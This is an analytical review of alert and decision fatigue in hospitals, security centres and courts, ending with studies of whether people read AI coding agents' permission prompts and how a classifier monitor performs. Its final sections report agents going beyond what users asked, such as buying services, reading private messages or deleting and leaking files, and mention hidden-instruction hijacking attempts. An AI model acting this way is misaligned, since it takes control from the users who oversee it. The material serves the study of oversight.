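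*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq and colleagues, 2025) divides the research on remedies into software that handles alerts by itself, software that helps analysts handle them, and closer collaboration between analysts and software. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports a test of the first approach in a working centre. The system learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts they are likely to dismiss. Over six months it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

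If analysts were receiving twice as many alerts as they could check, a cut of that size would bring their utilisation down from 200% to 78%, so they could keep up. The false-negative rate is harder to interpret, because software that learns from analysts' decisions can also learn their mistakes. If analysts have been wrongly dismissing one kind of attack, the system may close those alerts too, and comparing it with their decisions would not reveal the error. People should therefore check a random sample of the alerts it closes, as with the insurer's supposedly safe claims.

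### Removing alarms and moving thresholds

Raising an alarm's threshold usually reduces false alarms but also makes it miss some real dangers. Suppose the monitor at the start of this section now catches 80 of the 100 dangers instead of 95, but gives false alarms in only 1% of safe checks. The number of alarms falls from 590 to 179, and 45% of them are real. If staff answered 60% of the old alarms and would answer 90% of the new ones, they would respond to 72 dangers instead of 57. If they were already answering every alarm, they would miss 15 more dangers, and the only benefit would be less work. Whether a less sensitive alarm is safer therefore depends on how much the response improves, which can't be judged from the number of alarms alone.

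*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a unit at Boston Medical Center that changed its default settings so that monitors sounded mainly for conditions that required action. Audible alarms fell by 89%. The hospital found no adverse events from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in or near arrest fell by half. The fall in emergency calls could be due to chance, because one unit has few such emergencies, or to other changes on the ward, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. The fall in alarms is too large to explain in those ways.

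Removing useless alerts may leave many poor ones behind. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings. Pharmacists overrode 93% of warnings before the change and still overrode 86% afterward. The override rate does not measure whether patients were any safer.

Teaching staff to manage alarms has also produced modest gains. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual and 47% afterwards. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without looking for the cause.

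More elaborate remedies include ranking alerts by severity, making doctors give a reason when they override a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor is likely to reject. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that each has proved feasible in single-site studies. Using machine learning this way calls for particular caution, because a doctor who habitually rejects good warnings would train the software to suppress them.

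### Waiting before sounding

Many alarms end before anyone could respond. In a 2009 study, Görges and two colleagues stationed an observer outside one patient's room at a time in an American intensive-care unit. In 200 hours, the observer recorded 1,214 alarms with a median length of 17 seconds. Staff acted on 23% and ignored or silenced 41%. No qualified person came for the remaining 36%.

With a short delay, a monitor sounds only if the problem persists. Görges calculated that waiting 14 seconds would have removed about half of the alarms that nobody acted on, and waiting 19 seconds would have removed 67%. Some other alarms were triggered by care itself, such as washing patients or clearing their airways. If the equipment could also have recognised these activities, the number of alarms without a useful response would have fallen from 934 to 274.

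Görges calculated the 67% from recorded alarms and did not test the delay on patients. The study classified alarms by how staff responded, not by whether the patient was in danger, so an important alarm that everyone ignored would count as one worth removing. The 67% is therefore not a measure of the reduction in false alarms, and it does not show how many useful alarms a delay would have suppressed.

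Drew and colleagues offer firmer grounds for delaying one type of alarm. Monitors in a 16-bed heart unit gave about 200 alarms a day for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical signal that can reveal a poor blood supply. By the usual definition, a change must last at least a minute to count as a sign of poor supply, but only 9% of the 6,196 alarms lasted more than a minute. A one-minute delay would therefore have cut the alarms to about 17 a day, though this too is a calculation and not a trial result. Almost all the alarms removed would have been too short to meet the medical definition.

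Delaying alarms makes real ones sound later. A 19-second delay adds little to the 3.3 minutes that nurses in Philadelphia typically took to reach a child in intensive care. It would matter more when a heart stops and a nurse is in the next room, so a hospital should exempt the alarms for which seconds count. A delay can also hide a pattern. A newborn whose oxygen level repeatedly drops for 20 seconds may need help, but a 30-second delay would prevent the alarm from sounding for any of those drops.

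### Grouping related alarms

Delays don't help when a lasting problem sets off many alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, only when it begins and ends. The patient with 211 alarms an hour had this condition, and a handful of messages could have replaced more than 15,000 alarms. Similarly, grouping would have turned Citigroup's 711 warnings about one mistaken order into a single message with the size of the sale at the top.

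Software that groups alarms has to identify which ones share a cause, and this is hardest in an emergency like the one at Milford Haven, where the cause is unknown. If it groups too many alarms together, it can hide a second fault among the alarms caused by the first. A refinery could reduce this risk by still showing the few alarms that require an immediate shutdown on their own.

Suppressing repeats is a simpler form of grouping. In the New York data, about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians accepted about one in eight repeats of reminders they had first rejected, but only one in a thousand repeats of rejected drug warnings. A clinic could hide repeats of rejected drug warnings and lose almost no accepted ones, but hiding repeated reminders would mean some patients missed vaccinations and tests.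 Ancker and colleagues proposed reducing repeats but did not test it.

Some information is more useful when it arrives together. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted one alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering whether the results are in. Such an alert saves doctors from checking repeatedly, and it can wait for the last result as long as urgent results are still sent immediately.

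### Delivering messages at set times

Batching goes further by holding unrelated messages until a set time. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each participant's notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or never. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

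People who received their notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones 37 times a day on average, compared with 57 for those with normal notifications. They also reported less stress, better concentration and higher productivity. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise had no clear effect. Switching notifications off altogether did not improve attention and made people more anxious, apparently because they worried about missing something. Those with three batches a day also worried more about this, but were not significantly more anxious.

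These benefits are self-reported, except for the count of unlocks. Fitz and colleagues measured many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Nearly a third of those who started completed too few surveys to be included, but dropout rates were similar whether or not the app changed people's notifications. The experiment did not measure whether anyone missed an urgent message or did better work.

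The schedule that helped would also be far too slow for alarms. With deliveries at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, a message that arrives at a random time waits an average of three hours during the day and six overnight. Hourly delivery would cut the average wait to 30 minutes, but it brought almost none of the benefit. An organisation could reasonably batch routine reports and finished work if its software reliably recognises anything urgent and delivers it at once.

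## Does making many decisions wear people out?

Suppose the insurer's reviewer overturns ten of every hundred refusals in the first hour of the day but only four in the last. Decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or more passive, could explain the drop. For this reviewer, the passive choice is to let the refusal stand, because that takes the least effort. But the reviewer may instead be sleepy, short of time, used to seeing the same warning, or convinced by experience that the system is usually right. The refusals in the last hour may also contain fewer mistakes.

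These explanations predict different patterns in a record of successive decisions.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the record |
|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Easy choices become more common with each decision since the last rest, and less common after a break, at any time of day |
| Sleepiness | Performance follows the clock and the hours awake, so it can be poor on the first case of a night shift |
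| High workload | Time per case falls when the queue is long, even early in a shift |
| Habituation | The response weakens to one repeated warning but not to a new kind |
| Justified trust | Approvals rise as the system proves reliable and fall after the reviewer catches it in an error |
| Different cases | The change disappears when cases arrive in random order |

Researchers can't separate these causes using ordinary records, because by four o'clock a reviewer has made more decisions, been awake longer and perhaps fallen behind. The most informative comparison is between people who judge the same kind of case at the same time of day after making different numbers of decisions.

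### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from a study of Israeli judges. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were on other requests, such as to have a tracking device removed. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch.

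Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each of the day's three sessions. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and went back up after the meal. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the prisoner's crime, previous prison terms, time served and access to a rehabilitation programme.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had drained the judges, who then fell back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did seem to take less work. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in the session, only the number of cases predicted refusals. This would fit the idea that deciding itself tires people, but the two measures were too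 closely correlated for the analysis to separate them well. Danziger and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured the judges' mental state and could not tell whether rest, food or a better mood made the difference.

The conclusion depends on the order of cases being close to random. Danziger and colleagues said the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the judge knew nothing in advance about the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this later in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole, so refusals would bunch at the end of a session even if the judge never tired.

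Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds this reply incomplete because they did not report how much smaller the decline became, and their evidence against grouping by prison covered only five of the 50 days.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered another explanation, based on case length. Favourable rulings take longer, and a judge who wants to eat on time may avoid starting a case that looks long. The judge doesn't need to know how the case will end, because a thick file might be enough to suggest that it will take a while.

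Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires. The judge received 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, and ended each session when the next case would not fit within an hour. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases were short enough to fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones were. Favourable cases therefore made up about 13% of the cases that fit. The postponed cases opened the next session, which raised its early approval rate. The simulated approval rate fell from about 45% to near zero over a session without any fatigue.

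This explanation has gaps too. The simulated approval rate began at 45%, compared with 65% in the real data, and postponing cases until after lunch can't easily explain why approval was also high first thing in the morning. If the judge had no information about the length of the next case, the simulated drop was only about 15 percentage points, and it appeared only because Glöckner followed the original analysis in leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner estimated that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points.

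The size of the original effect is itself a reason to doubt it. Psychologists often compare two groups using d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Glöckner converted a drop from 65% to 5% into a d of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people this strongly, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

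In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern in newer data, covering Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008. The presence of lawyers did not seem to explain the pattern, and their tests gave little sign that judges' planning of sessions was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication, but it answers the two main objections more fully than the 2011 reply did.

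Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners released because they appeared earlier in a session were less likely to return to prison. If the order really was arbitrary, some of the late refusals did harm. The evidence that case order affects decisions is therefore stronger than its harshest critics allow, but nobody has shown that the number of decisions causes the effect. Meier and colleagues list hunger, bad mood and fatigue from choosing as possible reasons.

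Uncertainty about the cause matters because people use the study to argue for automation, and overestimating human fatigue makes machines look better by comparison. Chatziathanasiou found that writers on AI in law often cite the hungry judges study to answer concerns about biased algorithms, arguing that human judges are already arbitrary.

### Does willpower run out?

The theory behind the parole study is ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control is a limited resource that people use up and need time to restore. If making decisions draws on the same resource, a long run of them should leave less for the next one.

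In a typical experiment on ego depletion, half of the participants first do a task that demands self-control, while the others do an easier version. Everyone then does a different task that also demands self-control. If ego depletion is real, the participants who did the harder version should do worse on this second task.

An early meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 such comparisons and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62). With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 67% of the time. But journals tend to publish positive results. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that another meta-analysis found signs of this bias, and that its corrected estimate was close to zero.

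Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication with more than 2,100 participants in 23 laboratories, each of which fixed its procedure and analysis in advance. According to Drummond and Philipp (2017), in a commentary also titled *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, participants began with an easy or difficult task involving the letter "e", then had to respond quickly to a target while ignoring conflicting information. The effect size was d = 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With an effect of that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had done the difficult task would do worse about 51% of the time.

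Defenders of the theory blamed the first task. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in Baumeister's original version first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit. The replication left out the stage that created the habit, so its difficult task may not have demanded much self-control.

Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, and many colleagues tried again in 2021 with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. Each laboratory used one of two procedures intended to give depletion a fair test. In the planned analysis, the effect was d = 0.06, again not statistically significant. When the researchers included people whom their rules had excluded, the effect became significant but was still only 0.08. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also failed to find depletion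 in data from Many Labs 3, another project that ran the same experiments at many sites.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that even the study by Vohs and colleagues did not settle whether the effect exists. The effect may exist under conditions that the large studies failed to create. But if specialists struggle to produce it on purpose in dozens of laboratories, an employer has little reason to assume that it governs an ordinary afternoon's work.

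These experiments were short, however, and no participants judged cases for a whole shift. Decision fatigue could also occur without any resource running out. Thinking hard becomes unpleasant after a while, so people might gather less information and rely more on what they already expect. Testing that idea requires records of real work.

### Doctors, bankers and nurses

Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported in 2014 that American primary-care doctors prescribed more antibiotics for respiratory infections as a clinic session went on. The odds of a prescription were about 26% higher in the fourth hour than in the first. If 40% of patients received antibiotics in the first hour, about 46% would receive them in the fourth.

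*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation that an antibiotic is an easy choice because it satisfies the patient and shortens the visit. But a doctor who is running late has a reason to shorten visits even if they aren't mentally tired. Patients seen at the end of a session may also differ from those seen at the start.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of loan officers at a large bank, handles the order of cases better because the bank's software queued applications and officers could not choose which to decide next. They approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the day. Decision fatigue followed by recovery at lunch could explain the dip, but so could hunger or a daily rhythm in alertness.

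*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. One of the 23, a study of more than 600,000 earnings forecasts, found that analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. They also have less time for each forecast on those days, so high workload rather than fatigue could explain the result. The review describes the articles without combining their results into one estimate, and it can't correct for weaknesses that many of them share.

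One such weakness is that researchers can freely choose what counts as fatigue. They have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations and fewer grants of parole as signs of it. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that researchers seldom know beforehand which way fatigue should push a decision, but can easily explain the direction afterwards. Few studies had tested a prediction that researchers committed to before seeing the data.

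Andersson and colleagues looked for signs of decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses ask about symptoms and rate how urgently the caller needs care, from "wait" to "immediately". The journal *Communications Psychology* accepted their plan in May 2024, before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, since sending someone for care is the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

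The main comparison used the hours between 1 pm and 5 pm, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups received callers from the same pool in effectively random order. A second comparison was between busy runs of calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes.

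Nurses near the end of their shift rated calls only 0.07 points more urgent on the five-point scale (plausible range about 0 to 0.15). Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (plausible range 6% lower to 20% higher). Before breaks, both differences went slightly against the prediction.

These ranges rule out effects as large as those in the best-known studies. Emil Persson, one of the researchers, had earlier reported that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients they saw in a half-day session and about 20% of the last. Andersson and colleagues designed their test to detect an effect half that size, or odds about 50% higher.

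The study also reports that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This figure depends on which effect sizes the analysis treats as plausible. It exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the analysis gave a lot of weight to enormous effects that nobody expected. In a rough recalculation using effects of about the size the study was designed to detect, the urgency comparison between shifts barely favours either possibility. The other three comparisons still favour no effect, by factors of roughly 2, 11 and 14. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a very small one.

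In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 am, 19.3% at 6 pm and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise more likely reflects differences in who calls at each hour than fatigue, for instance because ordinary clinics are closed in the evening. A researcher who used time of day as a measure of fatigue could have reported the same figures as strong support for decision fatigue.

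The test is limited as evidence about accuracy because it measured how nurses rated calls, not whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses overrated more calls but also underrated more, the average rating would hardly change. The nurses also had software to guide their questions, which may have kept their judgements steady. And they took about 21 calls in a typical shift, far fewer than the decisions a reviewer of automated output may face.

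### "AI brain fry"

People who supervise AI do report a kind of exhaustion. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies in January 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that 58% of the sample had no management role and 41% were leaders.

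The survey asked people whether they had ever had brain fry, and 14% of those who used AI at work said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. ITPro reported that the rate was highest in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% in management. These figures come from much smaller groups than the full sample, so the differences between occupations are less certain.

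The people most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. Bedard and colleagues linked the strain to intensive oversight and the extra work that AI created, not to every use of AI. Other patterns of use can help reduce burnout, according to the article's opening, which beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reproduces.

Someone who oversees five agents makes more decisions than someone who oversees one, but also switches between tasks more often, has more to keep in mind and probably has more work overall. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of these differences, or even show that people were overseeing agents before they became fatigued. Julie Bedard told Axios that the problem affected people seen as high performers. Such people may both take on more agents and work longer hours.

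The question also required workers to judge both whether they had been mentally exhausted and whether AI was the cause, and people are often wrong about why they are tired. A yes meant only that they had felt this way at least once, so one bad afternoon counted the same as daily exhaustion.

Bedard and colleagues list several harms reported by workers, including more errors, "decision fatigue" and a greater intention to quit. Unlike the Swedish records, these reports do not show whether a person's hundredth decision differed from their first. The survey is better evidence that some people find supervising AI unpleasant. That is enough reason for an employer to act, since an exhausted reviewer may leave even if their decisions are still sound.

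### Which worries about tired reviewers remain?

Even if general decision fatigue is weak or absent, reviewers can still fail in most of the ways that worry employers. As Mackworth found, attention lapses during a long watch for rare events, even if the watcher makes few decisions. A reviewer who has been awake all night may judge badly from the first case. Too little time for each case can weaken review, as it seems to have done for patent examiners. Even well-rested people can stop paying attention to repeated or useless alerts.

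These problems need different responses. An employer can shorten night shifts to deal with sleepiness, add staff to relieve time pressure and remove repeated warnings to reduce habituation. If reviewers approve nearly everything because the system is nearly always right, a break won't make them more suspicious, and much of their trust may be reasonable.

There is much less evidence that people become unreliable after some fixed number of decisions. Turan's simulation assumed such a decline, but none of the field studies found one. The Swedish data also don't suggest that a short break will noticeably change how people judge the next case. Breaks may still be worthwhile for comfort, or for restoring attention in jobs that consist mostly of watching.

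An insurer could test whether its own reviewers get worse during a shift by planting the same kinds of error in the first and last hours, in random order, and comparing how many they catch. It would need about 290 planted errors in each hour to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 70%. If reviewers check 27 claims per hour and there is one planted error per 50 claims, one reviewer would take more than two years to reach that number, while a team of 40 would take about 14 working days.

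## Do people check what AI agents ask them to approve?

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a loop. The user describes a task, and a language model replies with an instruction, for example to read a file or run a test. A program called the harness carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Before some steps, the harness stops and asks the user to allow or refuse the action.

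*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems and finds that most ask users to approve single commands or single calls to an outside service. This leads to many prompts, because even one job, such as fixing a bug, may take dozens of commands. If an agent issues 200 commands in an afternoon and the user needs 20 seconds to understand each, checking them all takes more than an hour, and the agent waits each time. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". After many such requests, people may start approving them without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

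### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of whether people read permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

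Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that judges an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's figures imply the following overlap between the testers' refusals and the classifier's blocks.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
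| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, though people might do better if they saw only a few prompts a day.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Most of them either did not read the prompt or saw no reason to refuse it.

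The drop may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it put the dangerous prompt at a random position. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly or who had longer, duller tasks. They might have approved the command just as readily at the start.

The setting could have made testers more or less careful than usual. They worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of 107 practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so developers may be more careful with their own files. But people often behave better when they know someone is watching, as some of the filmed nurses in Philadelphia said they had.

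Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. That figure matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking all commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

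Most of the blocks could still be false alarms, as with hospital monitors. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. But the agent usually responds to a false alarm by trying another approach, so false alarms rarely take up anyone's attention.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that it would replace most prompts with the classifier, and it advertises that business customers who use this "auto mode" produce about 25% more pull requests. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands, and if they resembled those the classifier was designed to catch, the classifier would look more accurate than it is. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve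 actions, but noted that it still missed 11%. He also wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim, that no attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions had succeeded in auto mode. The latest Claude models had resisted 99.9% of those attempts without the classifier, so that test shows little about what the classifier adds.

A gap of 75 percentage points is unlikely to come entirely from these weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that people working through a long series of mostly routine prompts will miss most of the dangerous ones. It does not show how well someone would do with one important action to check and a reason to care about it.

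### Why other people refused more often

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much higher refusal rates in an independent experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused these seven 59.6% of the time.

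Participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants had no long run of harmless requests to get used to. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

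In a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Removing harmless prompts therefore did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes.

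Developers' own accounts suggest more careful checking than the tester study found. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. Three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, but this requires noticing that a request is risky, which is easy to miss when skimming. A third said they had become less careful over time.

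### Commands, plans and finished work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence, because if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The tester study is more informative because the right answer was known to be "no".

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The same level of attention could therefore produce both rates. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, whereas refusing a command often just holds up the work.

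A better reason to review plans is that users know what they want and can often tell whether a plan would achieve it, even when they can't interpret a particular command. Reviewing a plan also replaces many interruptions with one decision. However, an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

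Even a careful user cannot judge some commands from the prompt alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to send a file looks the same whether the file contains public prices or customers' home addresses.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do. People report disasters more often than successful refusals, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail. But in some cases,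 even a fully alert user with more time to read would not have had enough information to make an informed decision.

Zhong and colleagues therefore want users to review effects instead of commands. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of every file it added, altered or deleted. Users must still approve access to sensitive files in advance, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained on the list for the user to reject, which protects users only if they read it.

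An agent can combine different units of review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the coding agent Devin asks users to approve its plan and, later, the finished pull request. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action, so they don't have to keep refusing versions of the same idea.

### From approving to watching

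Many users have already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Without a classifier, these users would often have had no check on the agent's actions.

People who approve actions automatically may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each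 action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but not all interruptions are safety checks. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks that need more steering, and even users who are watching can step in too late.

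### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

Developers usually get another chance to find mistakes when an agent submits its finished code as a pull request. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, made by 400 people over seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and the study compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

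The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first group to 0.79 in the last. The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In the second half, 52% of reviewers approved more, 28% approved less and the rest did not change.

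Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely, had too much work, or learned from experience that the code deserved more trust. They favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. In their view, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as thoroughly as before.

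This argument is weak because comments don't measure how closely reviewers read the code. If the code contained fewer mistakes, careful reviewers would comment less and approve more. It can also be reasonable to spend less time checking a more reliable source, as Bartolucci and Vivo's formula implies. All the agents with enough reviews to compare were updated in 2025, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

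In January, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, approval of the human pull requests had fallen to 29%, while approval of the agents' had risen to about ten percentage points above that. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but they could have approved more of the agents' work either because the agents improved or because reviewers got used to their code.

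Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This also suggests that better code isn't the whole explanation, because improvements would have reached everyone at about the same time and approval would depend mainly on the date. But each person's experience also grows with time, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to reliably separate the effect of experience from that of the date.

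The longer waits suggest that workload played some part, but they include the hours when a pull request sat unopened, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. Researchers could test whether scrutiny declined by having experts re-examine early and late pull requests without knowing their dates or outcomes. If the late ones contained just as many faults but reviewers had approved more of them, the evidence for a decline would be much stronger.

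*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agents' merged pull requests on GitHub that had received no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human work. The paper presents this as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result, but both could be true if projects started reviewing more of the agents' work while individual reviewers spent less effort on each piece.

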